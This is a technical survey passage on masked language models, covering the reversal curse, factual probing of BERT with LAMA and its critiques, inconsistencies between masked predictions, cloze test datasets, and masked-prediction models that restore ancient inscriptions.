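*The Factorization Curse* (Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues, 2024) describes the reversal curse as one case of a wider problem. By the chain rule, correct predictions for a text multiply to the same probability whatever order they are made in, but a network trained to predict in only one order can do that perfectly and still be useless in another. The "factorization curse" is a model's failure to give the same joint distribution when it predicts in an order it wasn't trained on.

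On this account, BERT's random masks should help, because they sometimes hide the earlier part of a fact and leave the later part visible. Kitouni and colleagues give two reasons why a fixed masking rate may still fail. First, a name can be longer than the usual masked span, so some of its tokens nearly always stay visible and make the rest easy to guess. Second, a model trained at only one rate may do badly when it generates a whole answer, because the amount of hidden text changes along the way. They propose varying the masking rate, as masked diffusion models do.

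They compared these methods on made-up pairs of token sequences and on 10,000 synthetic biographies. For the pairs, the model had to produce either sequence from the other. For the biographies, it had to produce a birth date from a name, or a name from a birth date.

| Test | Next-token | Best of three fixed rates (15%, 40%, 85%) | Varied rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs, trained order | 100% | 27% | 100% |
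| Pairs, reversed | 0% | 28% | 100% |
| Biographies, name to date | 100% | 8% | 100% |
| Biographies, date to name | 0% | 8% | 68% |

Fixed-rate masking removed the difference between the two directions, mostly because it performed poorly in both. The models in the main comparison had different designs, which could have affected the result, but the researchers report consistent findings when they used the same design for every method.

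Suppose a name takes six tokens and a birth date takes four. At a 15% masking rate, only one mask in 168,000 hides the whole name and leaves the whole date visible. With a varied rate, one in 2,300 does. Kitouni and colleagues suggest that the rarity of such masks may also explain why the varied-rate model was slow to learn to predict names from dates. Its accuracy on that task was still rising after 20,000 steps, long after it had mastered predicting dates from names.

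Rarity can't be the whole explanation, though. A fixed masking rate of 85% produces the same useful mask once in 5,200 texts, but it did no better on the biographies than a rate of 40%. Another likely reason is that the amount of hidden text shrinks as the model writes out the name, until only one position in ten is still hidden at the last token. A model trained at 85% has had almost no practice with so little hidden text, and a model trained at 15% has had almost none with the larger amount hidden at the start.

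The 8% score for birth dates seems to conflict with GBERT's success on the same kind of detail, but the two experiments differed in several ways, including how the models answered. GBERT filled a row of [MASK] symbols whose length matched the answer, while Kitouni and colleagues had their models write from left to right. A low score for fixed-rate masking may therefore reflect both what such a model has stored and how badly it writes from left to right.

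A model could also pass a reversal test by treating every relation as if it worked both ways, so that "Alice likes Bob" would also mean that Bob likes Alice. To check for this, Kitouni and colleagues used chains in which A leads to B and B leads to C. A model that ignores direction can't tell whether B leads to A or to C. Models trained with varied-rate masking scored 100% in both directions, so they weren't making this mistake. Models trained with the best fixed masking rate, 40%, scored 77% forwards and 35% backwards.

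Other researchers have changed the data instead of the training task. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proposed also training next-token models on reversed text, with chosen phrases such as names kept intact. Kitouni and colleagues found that reversing the text while keeping entities whole solved the task, but reversing every token left the score for reversed pairs at 0%. Keeping entities whole requires someone to mark them in advance, which varied-rate masking does not. The advantage of varied rates was smaller on Wikipedia text, where the model answered 7.9% of reversed questions, compared with 2.7% for fixed-rate masking.

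### Hiding the source

In all these comparisons, masked training differs from next-token training in several ways at once. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) looked for the part of masked training responsible for its effect by controlling which words the masks could hide.

Each invented fact had the form "A > B", where A is the source, B is the target and ">" is the relation. The reversed form was "B < A". Many facts appeared in training in both orders, so that a model could learn that "<" is the reverse of ">". The test facts appeared in training only as "A > B", and the model then had to complete "B <" with A.

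The simplest dataset, Simple Reversal, has 1,000 entities, 20 relations and three-token facts. The researchers held back the reversed form of 200 facts and trained small models from scratch on the remaining 39,800 sequences. A second dataset has sentences about nonsense words, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". A third uses Berglund and colleagues' imaginary celebrities. The researchers fine-tuned BERT-Large (340 million parameters) on these last two datasets.

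They also tested a method to give a next-token model some of the benefits of masking, from *Closing the Data-Efficiency Gap Between Autoregressive and Masked Diffusion LLMs* (Pan, Hahami and colleagues, 2025). Each training example contains a masked copy of the text followed by the complete text, which the model learns to write. For the two language datasets, they used a Gemma 3 model with 4 billion parameters.

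| Dataset | Masked prediction | Next-token with a masked copy | Source never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Reversal | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Imaginary celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

Ordinary next-token training scored close to 0% throughout. Masked prediction scored much higher than the masked-copy method on the language datasets. However, BERT-Large and Gemma differ in size, design and earlier training, so the table doesn't show which method is better in general.

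The last column is more informative because only the masks differ. The model still saw A in every test fact, and the masks still hid the relation and the target. Without practice at predicting A from B, the model never answered a reversed question correctly, even though it read in both directions.

Hiding the source was necessary but not always sufficient. On Simple Reversal, Coda-Forno and colleagues tried hiding every combination of parts. The masked-copy method always had some success when the source was hidden at least some of the time, but masked prediction worked reliably only when both the source and the target were hidden.

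The successful models also learned more than the pairing of A and B. After training on "femp are more dangerous than glon", a model that had only paired the two words would complete "glon are more dangerous than [MASK]" with "femp". The models never made this mistake when tested with such prompts on Simple Reversal and the nonsense words.

### One stored fact or two

A person who learns that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies* seems to learn one fact that they can use in either direction. Coda-Forno and colleagues asked whether the successful models also store a single fact, or store "A > B" and "B < A" separately.

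The researchers compared the network's internal vectors at the point where it produces the answer, which for masked prediction is the [MASK] in "A > [MASK]" and in "B < [MASK]". They measured the angle between the two vectors and averaged the results over 20 facts. If both directions used one shared representation, the two vectors should be closer to each other than to those of other facts. The vectors were far apart in both kinds of model, and in the masked-prediction model, a fact's reverse was about as distant as an unrelated fact.

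Two distant vectors could still have a regular connection. In some systems that represent words as vectors, the step from "man" to "king" is close to the step from "woman" to "queen". Reversing a fact might likewise mean taking the same step every time. To look for one, the researchers calculated

$$\Delta_{\text{rev}}=\text{fact}_1-\text{reverse of fact}_1\qquad\text{and}\qquad \Delta_2=\text{fact}_1-\text{fact}_2$$

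and trained a linear probe to tell the two kinds of difference apart. The second fact shared the first one's source, shared its relation or was unrelated to it. For the masked-copy method, the probe could not distinguish reversals from steps to unrelated facts. For masked prediction, it mainly confused reversals with steps to other facts about the same source.

Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the models behave as if they store the two directions as separate entries. They add that a linear probe can't rule out a systematic nonlinear link between the two entries.

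The evidence for separate entries is weaker than this caveat suggests. The two vectors have to produce different words, B in one case and A in the other, so they should differ at that point even if the network used a shared fact earlier in its calculation. The tests could also miss a simple rule that connects every fact with its reverse. Suppose the first half of each vector described one entity, the second half described the other, and reversing a fact swapped the halves. The vector (1, 0, 0, 1) would become (0, 1, 1, 0), which is at right angles to it. Across many facts, the differences between the paired vectors would point in opposite directions equally often, so a linear probe would do no better than chance. Both tests would then suggest separate storage despite the rule.

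It is also uncertain which model shows stronger grouping by source. The distance test showed stronger grouping in the masked-copy model, but the researchers interpreted the probe results as showing stronger grouping in the masked-prediction model.

### Why practice in one order helps in the other

Hiding A in "A is B" teaches a model to complete "[MASK] is B", where the clue comes after the gap. In the reversed question, "B is [MASK]", the clue comes before the gap. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* that random masking, the usual explanation, doesn't on its own explain why learning the first should help with the second.

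Their answer uses a network with a single attention layer. When B is visible at position $j$, it adds

$$\alpha_{i,j}\,Y_{A,B}$$

to the score for answering A at the masked position $i$. The attention weight $\alpha_{i,j}$ is how strongly the gap draws on B, and it depends on their positions. $Y_{A,B}$ is how strongly B counts as evidence for A, and it is the same wherever B stands. If training on "[MASK] is B" raises $Y_{A,B}$ to 10, and the gap in "B is [MASK]" gives B an attention weight of 0.3, then B adds 3 points to A's score in the reversed question, although the model has never seen that order.

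Jeon and colleagues proved that each training step that hides A and shows B raises $Y_{A,B}$, the model's score for answering A when shown B, and lowers the scores for all other answers. Next-token training on "A is B" instead raises $Y_{B,A}$, a separate score for answering B when shown A. If all scores start at zero, next-token training leaves $Y_{A,B}$ at zero, so the model guesses at random when shown B and asked for A.

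The theory also requires that the gap attends to B after the reversal. Jeon and colleagues proved that the attention scores in the two orders have a positive average correlation under certain assumptions about the network's vectors. They describe the main assumption as an idealization that real models may not satisfy.

The experiments tested the account on sequences of ten tokens, each containing a lowercase letter, its capital, and zeros in the other places. In training, the lowercase letter always came before its capital. The network then had to recover the lowercase letter from the capital, both in the trained order and in reverse. The experiments also varied how the network represents position. Learned absolute positions mix position into what each word contributes, so $Y_{A,B}$ is no longer a single shared number. The two relative methods, RoPE and ALiBi, affect only the attention weights,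 and ALiBi should preserve attention best after a reversal.

| One-layer model | Trained order | Reversed order |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token | 99.8% | 0.0% |
| Masked, learned absolute positions | 98.3% | 11.5% |
| Masked, RoPE | 99.3% | 43.1% |
| Masked, ALiBi | 99.7% | 99.8% |

The results follow the predicted order. They also show that the training task isn't the only influence, since the three masked models had different results despite differing only in how they represented position. BERT uses absolute positions, so under the theory it should show little transfer. Its 86.4% on the imaginary celebrities may be partly due to the other facts it saw in both orders, which the one-layer models never had.

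This theory fits the idea of two entries, but it divides them differently than Coda-Forno and colleagues describe. $Y_{A,B}$ and $Y_{B,A}$ are separate numbers, so recalling A from B and recalling B from A are separate skills. Each number, however, applies to both word orders. The theory also explains the 0% scores. If the masks never hide A, no training step raises $Y_{A,B}$, and every step that predicts another word with B visible lowers it slightly.

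The one-layer model is too simple in that $Y_{A,B}$ does not depend on the relation, so B would count as evidence for A even in "glon are more dangerous than [MASK]". The models that Coda-Forno and colleagues trained did not make that error, so they must combine the entity with the relation in a way that the theory leaves out. Jeon and colleagues say that the theory doesn't explain how a model learns what an inverse relation means.

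Larger models show a similar but weaker pattern. Jeon and colleagues fine-tuned LLaDA-8B on parent-child facts stated in one order. It correctly answered 44–48% of the reversed questions, while three next-token models correctly answered between 0.5% and 16%. The facts were about real celebrities, so earlier training may have contributed.

### Facts in full view

He, Wei and colleagues (2026) argue in *DiffER* that masked diffusion models still suffer from the reversal curse. They trained LLaDA on 1,513 statements of the form "A's parent is B", with random masks. They then fine-tuned it on questions such as "A's parent is whom?", hiding only the answer, which was always the parent.

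LLaDA answered "Who is A's parent?" correctly 92.0% of the time. It scored 46.7% on "Who is B's child?" and 24.9% on "Whose parent is B?", both of which ask for the child. It also scored only 24.5% on "Whose child is A?", which asks for the parent, as training did, but in different words. Much of the drop therefore comes from unfamiliar wording rather than the reversal. When the second stage hid the child instead, with the question "B's child is whom?", the score on "Who is B's child?" rose to 94.8%, and the score on "Who is A's parent?" fell to 47.9%.

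He and colleagues attribute some of the errors to masks that hide only part of a name, such as "New" in "New York". Their remedy masks whole names and adds some reversed statements and examples of inverse relations, but it raised the two scores for recalling the child to only 49.8% and 26.3%.

The clearest result about hiding comes from Coda-Forno and colleagues, who trained a masked model on "A > B" with masks that could hide A or the relation but never B. The model needed B to predict A, yet it scored 0% when asked to complete "A > [MASK]", which kept the same order as in training. They suggest that the same thing may happen when developers fine-tune chatbots only on the answers, since the model never has to produce the questions. Masking a part of a fact doesn't guarantee that a model can recall it, but in these experiments the models never recalled a part that the masks had always left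 visible.

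## Fill-in-the-blank tests of trained models

In experiments with invented facts, researchers control all of a model's training text, but the models people use were trained on ordinary text. To test what a trained model can recall, researchers give it sentences with a blank to fill in, usually without further training. A right answer can have several explanations, and researchers have argued since 2019 about which ones apply.

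### Asking BERT for facts

*Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) introduced the best-known test, LAMA. It takes facts from databases, each consisting of a subject, a relation and an object, such as Dante, "born in" and Florence. A hand-written template for each relation turns the fact into a sentence, "Dante was born in [MASK]". The model ranks about 21,000 words for the blank and scores a point only if it ranks the correct answer first. Every answer is a single token, so the model never has to fill several gaps at once.

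The researchers compared BERT-Large with two other methods. One always gave the most common answer for each relation. The other was a program that extracts facts from text, which the researchers gave sentences stating the tested facts and extra help in matching names.

| Facts from Wikidata | Number | BERT-Large | Most common answer | Extraction program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one (capitals) | 937 | 74.5% | 1.8% | 10.0% |
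| Many-to-one (such as birthplaces) | 20,006 | 34.2% | 23.9% | 33.8% |
| Many-to-many (such as shared borders) | 13,096 | 24.3% | 22.0% | 36.7% |
| All | 34,039 | 32.3% | 22.0% | 33.8% |

BERT nearly matched the extraction program overall, without access to the relevant sentences during the test. It scored far higher than the program on capitals. But on the other two kinds of fact, always giving the most common answer would have achieved 70% and 90% of BERT's score.

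The correct word was among BERT's first ten choices about 60% of the time, so BERT often ranked it highly even when its first choice was wrong. But Petroni and colleagues cautioned that BERT might have learned only which names appear together. Such a model would correctly complete "Dante was born in" with "Florence", but it might also give that answer for "Dante died in", although he died in Ravenna.

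### Negated, misleading and reworded questions

If BERT relies on which words often occur together, adding "not" should hardly change its answers. Kassner and Schütze (2019) tested this in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* by negating LAMA's sentences. BERT-Large gave "fly" a probability of about 61% in "Birds can [MASK]" and 74% in "Birds cannot [MASK]". On the many-to-one facts, negation left its first choice unchanged 45% of the time.

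Negated sentences work poorly in fill-in-the-blank tests, though, because a sentence like "Platonism is not named after [MASK]" has thousands of true answers. People also rarely deny something unless a reader might have expected it, so even the best predictor of real text might favour names connected with the subject.

In a second experiment, Kassner and Schütze trained a BERT model from scratch on an artificial corpus with equal numbers of positive and negative sentences, such as "x is good" and "x is not bad". For 30% of the subjects, they held out either the positive or the negative sentences for testing. The model filled about 90% of the blanks correctly in sentences it had seen and about 20% in the held-out ones. After fine-tuning on sentences labelled true or false, it classified every unseen sentence correctly. The model could therefore learn how "not" changes a sentence's meaning,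 but filling blanks in this small corpus had not taught it to do so.

The same researchers also put a misleading word, which they called a misprime, in front of a question, as in "Talk? Birds can [MASK]". BERT-Large then gave "talk" a probability of about 82% and "fly" about 8%. They used only questions that BERT had answered correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. On the many-to-one facts, a random word lowered accuracy to 78%, and a correct answer to a similar question lowered it to 52%. A wrong answer that BERT had ranked highly lowered it the most, to 40%, and to 0.5% for one set of birthplaces. Putting twenty neutral sentences between the misprime and the question raised accuracy on the many-to-one facts only to 59%.

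Choosing the added word from BERT's own ranking targets the model's weak spots, and this method will find weak spots in any model. The odd format may also change the right prediction, because a writer who asks "Kiev?" may well go on to mention Kiev. The more natural sentence "Tancred, regent of Antioch, played a role in the conquest of [MASK]" avoids the format problem, and BERT still answered "Antioch" instead of "Jerusalem".

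Rewording a question does not change its correct answer. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, collected 328 templates for 38 relations, such as "Seinfeld originally aired on [MASK]" and "Seinfeld premiered on [MASK]". They restricted each model to words that were correct answers for at least one subject, which makes the task easier than LAMA. The table covers the 31 relations with a single correct answer per subject.

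| Model | Right with the original wording | Same answer to two wordings | Right with every wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Large | 48.1% | 61.1% | 29.5% |
| BERT-Large, trained by masking whole words | 48.7% | 60.9% | 29.3% |
| RoBERTa-large | 43.2% | 56.3% | 22.5% |
| Most common answer | 23.1% | 100% | 23.1% |

BERT-Large correctly gave Amsterdam as the birthplace of the Dutch statesman Adriaan Pauw, but completed "Adriaan Pauw is native to [MASK]" with "Madagascar". The middle column is a harsh measure, since one different answer among nine wordings makes 8 of the 36 pairs of wordings inconsistent. The last column is more worrying, because BERT-Large was right with every wording only 6 percentage points more often than a rule that ignores the subject.

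The bottom row also shows that agreement alone is not evidence of knowledge. Elazar and colleagues found this again when they trained BERT-Base to give matching answers on three relations and tested it on 25 others. Combined with ordinary masked prediction, this training raised the share of facts the model got right in every wording from 27.3% to 33.2%. Masked prediction alone, on the same sentences, accounted for about 60% of that gain. Without masked prediction, the model's answers agreed 80.8% of the time, but its accuracy fell to 16.9%. *Factual Consistency of Multilingual Pretrained Language Models* (2022) reports that multilingual models' answers agree considerably less often in languages other than English.

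### Better prompts and better guesses

Petroni and colleagues had argued from the start that LAMA's scores were a lower bound, because a different template might draw out a fact that theirs missed. *How to Query Language Models?* (2021) repeats the argument, noting that most relations can be phrased in several ways. Other researchers therefore searched for better prompts, tuning them on separate facts. The prompts they found didn't have to be grammatical English. One prompt for the position a person held was "[X] explorers voting municipal → consecrated [MASK]", where [X] is the person's name.

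Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, replaced the prompt's words with vectors and adjusted those directly. This raised BERT-Base's score on LAMA from 31.1% to 48.6%. They then ran the same search on a network with random parameters, which had not been trained on any text. The search still found prompts that produced correct answers, mostly by making the network give the most common answer every time. The "consecrated" prompt had a similar effect on the trained BERT, which gave "bishop" for every person in the test.

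Some facts are easy to guess from other facts. In one relation about continents, 72% of the examples have the answer "Antarctica". A simple classifier that counted words in the tuning facts scored 24.6% on LAMA without any language model. One pattern it used was that organisations with "football" in their names usually belong to FIFA.

Zhong and colleagues set aside the 10,546 facts that such methods could predict. On the remaining 23,493, BERT-Base scored 24.3% with the hand-written prompts and 33.0% with the tuned ones. Some of the improvement therefore probably came from BERT, though Zhong and colleagues caution that the harder facts may contain patterns their controls missed. The 24.3% is better evidence for LAMA's original claim, since hand-written prompts can't have picked up information from the tuning facts. BERT could still have guessed from names, for example by placing anyone with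 an Italian name in Rome. On a version of LAMA without the most helpful names, BERT-Base scored 21.8% with hand-written prompts, less than the 23.8% for always giving the most common answer.

Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, tested how far the prompt alone determines the answer. They built a second set of facts with the same 41 relations as LAMA, but made every answer to a relation equally common. The five most common correct answers covered 48% of the questions in LAMA and 8% in the new set. The five answers BERT-Large gave most often covered 58% of the questions in LAMA and 52% in the new set, so it kept giving the same popular answers, and its accuracy fell from 30.4% to 16.5%. The new set probably contains more obscure facts, which could explain part of the fall in accuracy but not why BERT-Large still gave a few answers so often.

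They also hid the subject, as in "[MASK] was born in [MASK]", and recorded the probability that BERT gave each possible answer in the second blank. In more than half of the relations, these probabilities correlated above 0.6 with those for the complete questions. This explains why some tuned prompts do surprisingly well. For the city where a person worked, the prompt "was born in" scored 40.3% and "used to work in" only 11.0%, because the cities BERT predicts after "born in" happen to match LAMA's answers better.

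Adding worked examples to the prompt, such as "Obama was born in Hawaii", raised BERT's accuracy from 30.4% to 36.2%. Most of the gain came from BERT choosing the right kind of word. Among candidates of the right kind, the correct answer moved up in BERT's ranking in 33% of cases and down in 31%. The largest gain, 43 points, was on citizenship, where accuracy had been zero with LAMA's ungrammatical template "[X] is [MASK] citizen". BERT filled that blank with adjectives such as "Danish", but the expected answer was the name of a country, so the zero was a result of the template and doesn't measure which countries BERT associates with which people.

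### What the defenders can still claim

*How Context Affects Language Models' Factual Predictions* (2020) helps a model by giving it a relevant passage along with the question, without any fine-tuning. When Cao and colleagues repeated this, BERT-Large's accuracy rose from 30.4% to 41.4%. It rose from 34.8% to 64.1% where the passage contained the answer and fell from 25.4% to 23.3% where it didn't. When they masked the answer wherever it appeared in the passage, accuracy was still 35.7%. The masked passages helped mainly when BERT could restore the answer from the words around it.

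Cao and colleagues call both effects answer leakage. The term is fair if the aim is to measure what BERT stores, but harsh for the second effect. Working out an answer that a passage doesn't state is good reading when a person does it, and a model that can do it is useful to anyone who can supply the passage.

The stronger defence is that models store facts that they don't always recall. Elazar and colleagues found that BERT-Large answered correctly for 65.7% of the facts in at least one wording, 48.1% in the original wording and 29.5% in every wording. *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (2024) tested many prompts for each fact and likewise found that models hold more than the best single template reveals. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), which tests recent large language models, defines storage and recall separately. A model has "encoded" a fact if some context makes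 it reproduce the fact, but it "knows" the fact only if it can recall it whatever the phrasing or direction of the question.

Under the stricter definition, at most a third of the facts Elazar and colleagues tested count as knowledge in BERT, and they did not test the facts in reverse. The looser definition needs a control for luck, because testing a fact with eight or nine wordings gives a model that many chances to guess it. A right answer is good evidence of stored knowledge when the model still gives it after the prompt is reworded and it can't be predicted from the name or the relation. A wrong answer to one template is weak evidence that the model lacks the fact, but the evidence is much stronger if the model fails on every reasonable wording.

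### Whether the answers fit together

Rewording a question tests whether a model answers it consistently. A more basic check uses different blanks in one sentence and needs no database of facts. If a model's answers all reflect one joint distribution, they must obey the rules of probability when combined. For example, a test could have a model fill the last two words of "She ordered hot tea", choosing only between "hot" and "cold" and between "tea" and "soup".

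| Blank | Model's answer | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| hot [MASK] | tea 2/3, soup 1/3 | "hot tea" is 2 times as common as "hot soup" |
| [MASK] soup | hot 3/4, cold 1/4 | "hot soup" is 3 times as common as "cold soup" |
| [MASK] tea | hot 1/2, cold 1/2 | "hot tea" is as common as "cold tea" |
| cold [MASK] | tea 2/3, soup 1/3 | "cold tea" is 2 times as common as "cold soup" |

By the first two rows, "hot tea" is 6 times as common as "cold soup". By the last two, it is only twice as common. Each answer looks reasonable, but no set of frequencies for the four phrases could produce them all. Answers that fit together must satisfy

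$$\frac{p(\text{tea}\mid\text{hot})}{p(\text{soup}\mid\text{hot})}\times\frac{p(\text{hot}\mid\text{soup})}{p(\text{cold}\mid\text{soup})}=\frac{p(\text{hot}\mid\text{tea})}{p(\text{cold}\mid\text{tea})}\times\frac{p(\text{tea}\mid\text{cold})}{p(\text{soup}\mid\text{cold})}$$

A masked model's predictions can contradict each other because it gives more probabilities than are needed to determine the joint distribution. Four phrases have three free probabilities, since the fourth follows from the others, but the four blanks above give four free numbers. A next-token model gives exactly three (one for the first word, and one for the second word after each possible first word), so its predictions can't contradict each other in this way, even before training.

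Young, Chen and You (2023), in *Inconsistencies in Masked Language Models*, applied the equation to RoBERTa using 7,431 sets of four phrases in web text. For each set, they calculated one of the eight probabilities from the other seven and compared it with the probability the model gave. In the tea example, the calculated probability of "tea" after "cold" is 200%, which is impossible and 3 times the probability the model gave. For RoBERTa-large, the logarithms of the two values differed by 0.79 on average, or a factor of 2.2. For the smaller RoBERTa-base, the average difference was 0.84, or a factor of 2.3.

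The factor of 2.2 may be less serious than it sounds. The equation multiplies and divides four ratios, so errors of about 22% in each could produce it. A program chose the alternative phrases, and some may have been so unlikely that errors in their probabilities would barely affect the training loss. The researchers say that different choices could change the numbers.

Contradictions matter more when they change a model's answer. Young and colleagues tested T5 (11 billion parameters) and UL2 (20 billion), masked models that can fill one gap with several words. Normally the gap comes after the question. In one variation, the mask also covered the last few words of the question, but the model was given those words as the start of its output, so it had the same information in a different arrangement. They used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional subjects. On subjects where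 UL2 already did reasonably well, two such arrangements led it to different answers 14% of the time on average. Comparing up to ten arrangements and taking the answer with the highest probability improved accuracy, so the model recovered information in some arrangements that it missed in others.

The best possible predictions under random masking all come from a single joint distribution, so if a model's answers contradict each other, at least one must be wrong. This check doesn't require knowing the true frequencies. But consistent answers can still be wrong: the model that gave code a probability of 75% instead of 50% would have shown no contradictions, because it drew all its predictions from one joint distribution.

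Contradictions affect what masked diffusion models write. *Reversing the text is not reversing the path* (2026) points out that such a model has a proper joint distribution for each filling order, but these distributions can differ. If the model in the tea example gave each word an even chance when both were hidden, it would write "hot soup" 17% of the time when filling from left to right and 38% from right to left. *DUEL* (2026) likewise treats one trained network as having a different distribution for each rule that chooses which gaps to fill.

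However, a model with consistent answers can still produce different output under different rules. *Low-Confidence Remasking Traps Flexibility* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of rule. Under the first, the program picks a position and then draws a word for it, and a model with consistent answers produces the same distribution of texts in any order. Under the second, which is common, the program draws a word for every gap, keeps only the one with the highest probability, and draws the rest again. Suppose two words are independent, and the options have probabilities of 90% and 10% for the first word and 60% and 40% for the second. Whenever the program draws the 10% option, it keeps the second word instead and draws the first word again. The rare option then appears in 1% of texts instead of 10%, although the model's predictions were exactly right. A fair comparison of filling orders therefore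 has to use the first kind of rule.

### Blanks that teachers and readers chose

School examiners routinely choose blanks that are hard but solvable, but the blanks in these tests were not chosen that way. *Large-scale Cloze Test Dataset Created by Teachers* (Xie, Lai and colleagues, 2017) introduced CLOTH, a collection of 99,433 examiners' questions from English exams in China. Each question offers four options for a word that a teacher has removed from a passage. In one story, Nancy opens the office door, finds nobody there and thinks, "I am the ___ to arrive." The options are "last", "second", "third" and "first", all grammatical.

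The best model at the time, a next-token model trained on a billion words, scored 70.7% when it saw three sentences. People who saw the whole passage scored 85.9%. When both saw only one sentence, people scored 71.3% and the model 69.5%, so nearly all the human advantage came from the wider passage.

To compare teachers' blanks with random ones, Xie and colleagues trained a smaller network on questions with randomly placed blanks. It answered 81.5% of new random questions correctly, but only 38.1% of the teachers' questions, where guessing would score 25%. A network of the same design, trained on teachers' questions, scored 48.4% on them. A high score on random blanks was therefore a poor guide to performance on teachers' blanks. However, the wrong options for the random blanks were random words, which are often easy to rule out, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the drop came from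 where the teachers placed the blanks.

LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage from a novel without being given options. Paperno, Kruszewski and colleagues selected the 10,022 passages in several steps (*The LAMBADA dataset*, 2016).

1. They discarded a passage if any of four simple language models gave its last word a probability of 0.175% or more.
2. One person, then a second, had to guess the word exactly after reading the whole passage.
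3. Up to ten other people saw only the final sentence and had three guesses each. If any of them found the word, the passage was out.

About one passage in 25 was kept. In one of them, a woman tells her companion that she has already focused and he only has to click the shutter. In the final sentence, he throws away his cigarette and takes the ___. The missing word is "camera".

None of the models that Paperno and colleagues tested in 2016 scored above 1%. This is partly because the first step in building the test kept only words to which similar models had given a low probability, just as the adversary in the coin example hid only tails. The test is fairer because two human readers also had to guess each word correctly, which shows that the passage contained enough clues.

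Both sets of scores come from networks older and much smaller than BERT's successors, so they don't indicate any limit on current models. By 2023, Young and colleagues were using LAMBADA to look for contradictions between a model's predictions under different masks, with several plausible last words that the model had proposed.

A wrong answer on either test is stronger evidence against a model than a wrong answer on LAMA, because people have found the missing word from the same text. Correct answers are harder to interpret. The missing word appears earlier in more than 80% of LAMBADA's passages, compared with less than 15% of the passages the human readers started with, and nearly half of the answers are names. A model could therefore do well by choosing a suitable name from the preceding sentences, without following much of the story. The passages that never mention the answer, about 16%,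 are a better test of whether a model has followed the story.

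## Recovering missing content in inscriptions and proteins

CLOTH and LAMBADA use words removed from known texts, so a model's predictions can be checked against the originals. A historian with a broken inscription has no original to check against, and a biologist who knows which amino acids make up a protein may not know the shape it folds into. Both can now get help from models trained by masked prediction.

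### Restoring damaged inscriptions

Ithaca is a network that restores ancient Greek inscriptions and estimates where and when they were written. Assael, Sommerschield and colleagues (2022), in *Restoring and attributing ancient texts using deep neural networks*, built it from 78,608 transcribed texts and kept about a tenth for testing.

Ithaca predicts single characters, because a break in the stone can run through the middle of a word. In training, runs of characters in a 50- to 768-character stretch of text are replaced with dashes, one per character, hiding up to half of the text. Run lengths follow a distribution meant to match the gaps in real inscriptions. The network predicts the hidden characters and learns from the log loss, as BERT does. To restore a gap, it fills one position at a time, starting with its most confident prediction, and keeps up to 100 candidate restorations. It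 then shows the historian the 20 most probable.

The original text of most damaged inscriptions is unknown, so Assael and colleagues tested Ithaca by hiding runs of one to ten characters in undamaged text. Two graduate students of ancient history, each with seven years of training, filled in some of the same gaps and could search Ithaca's training texts for similar wording. They also made restorations with access to 20 suggestions from Ithaca.

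| Who restored the text | Exactly right | Right answer in the top 20 | Character error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students alone | 25.3% | not measured | 59.6% |
| Pythia, an earlier model | 32.6% | 53.9% | 47.0% |
| Ithaca alone | 61.8% | 78.3% | 26.3% |
| Students with Ithaca | 71.7% | not measured | 18.3% |

If Ithaca's list included the right answer about as often for the students' gaps as for the whole test, and the students always chose from the list, they picked the right answer about 92% of the time when it was there. They seem to have been much better at recognising a good restoration than at thinking of one. But their score without help is a poor guide to what historians can do, because they averaged 50 restorations in two hours. Assael and colleagues also say that the experiment is not a direct comparison of people and machines.

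Google DeepMind's *Aeneas transforms how historians connect the past* (2025) describes Aeneas, a successor for Latin trained on more than 176,000 inscriptions. Aeneas also retrieves "parallels", inscriptions with similar wording or origins. For gaps of up to ten characters, its top 20 suggestions included the right one 73% of the time.

Twenty-three people tried Aeneas on 60 test inscriptions. They ranged from master's students to professors, according to AIhub's *AI for the ancient world* (2025). They first worked alone, then with either the model's parallels or both its parallels and its predictions. A press release from Nature Asia reports that historians working with Aeneas did better at restoring texts and identifying their origin than either did alone. The historians found the parallels useful in 90% of cases, and their confidence rose by 44%. The gain in accuracy matters more than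 the gain in confidence, since a plausible but wrong restoration could also raise a historian's confidence. Some of the improvement might have come from seeing the inscriptions a second time.

### When the damage is real

These scores probably overstate how well the models restore real gaps. The tests of Ithaca specified exactly how many characters were missing, but historians often have to estimate this from the spacing and the shape of the stone. When Aeneas was not given the length, its top-20 accuracy fell from 73% to 58%. Ithaca's main test also left out gaps of more than ten characters, which make up 17% of the gaps in the collection and a larger share of the missing text.

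Hiding characters in a transcript doesn't reproduce physical wear. *Deep Aramaic* makes this criticism of the artificially damaged Greek texts, which omit the writing material. On a real stone, a surviving stroke of a letter might rule out a restoration that fits the surrounding words.

Some damage was deliberate, so which text is missing can depend on what it said. After the Roman emperor Caracalla had his brother Geta killed, people chiselled Geta's name off monuments across the empire. Suppose intact texts suggest a 20% chance that a gap once held Geta's name. If chisellers removed 90% of Geta's names and ordinary wear destroyed 5% of the others, the chance is actually 82%. A model trained on randomly placed gaps would not account for this. The erasures also make Geta's name rarer in the model's training data than it was on the original monuments.

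Another difficulty is that Ithaca learned partly from editors' guesses. Editors print their proposals for missing words in square brackets, and Assael and colleagues kept these proposals in the training data to have more text. Some of the supposedly undamaged text in Ithaca's tests may therefore be guesswork too. Assael and colleagues reply that Ithaca offers several suggestions for a scholar to weigh and doesn't present any of them as certain. That is a good answer to the worry that people will treat a restoration as fact, but a model that copies editors' habitual mistakes will still get a higher score.

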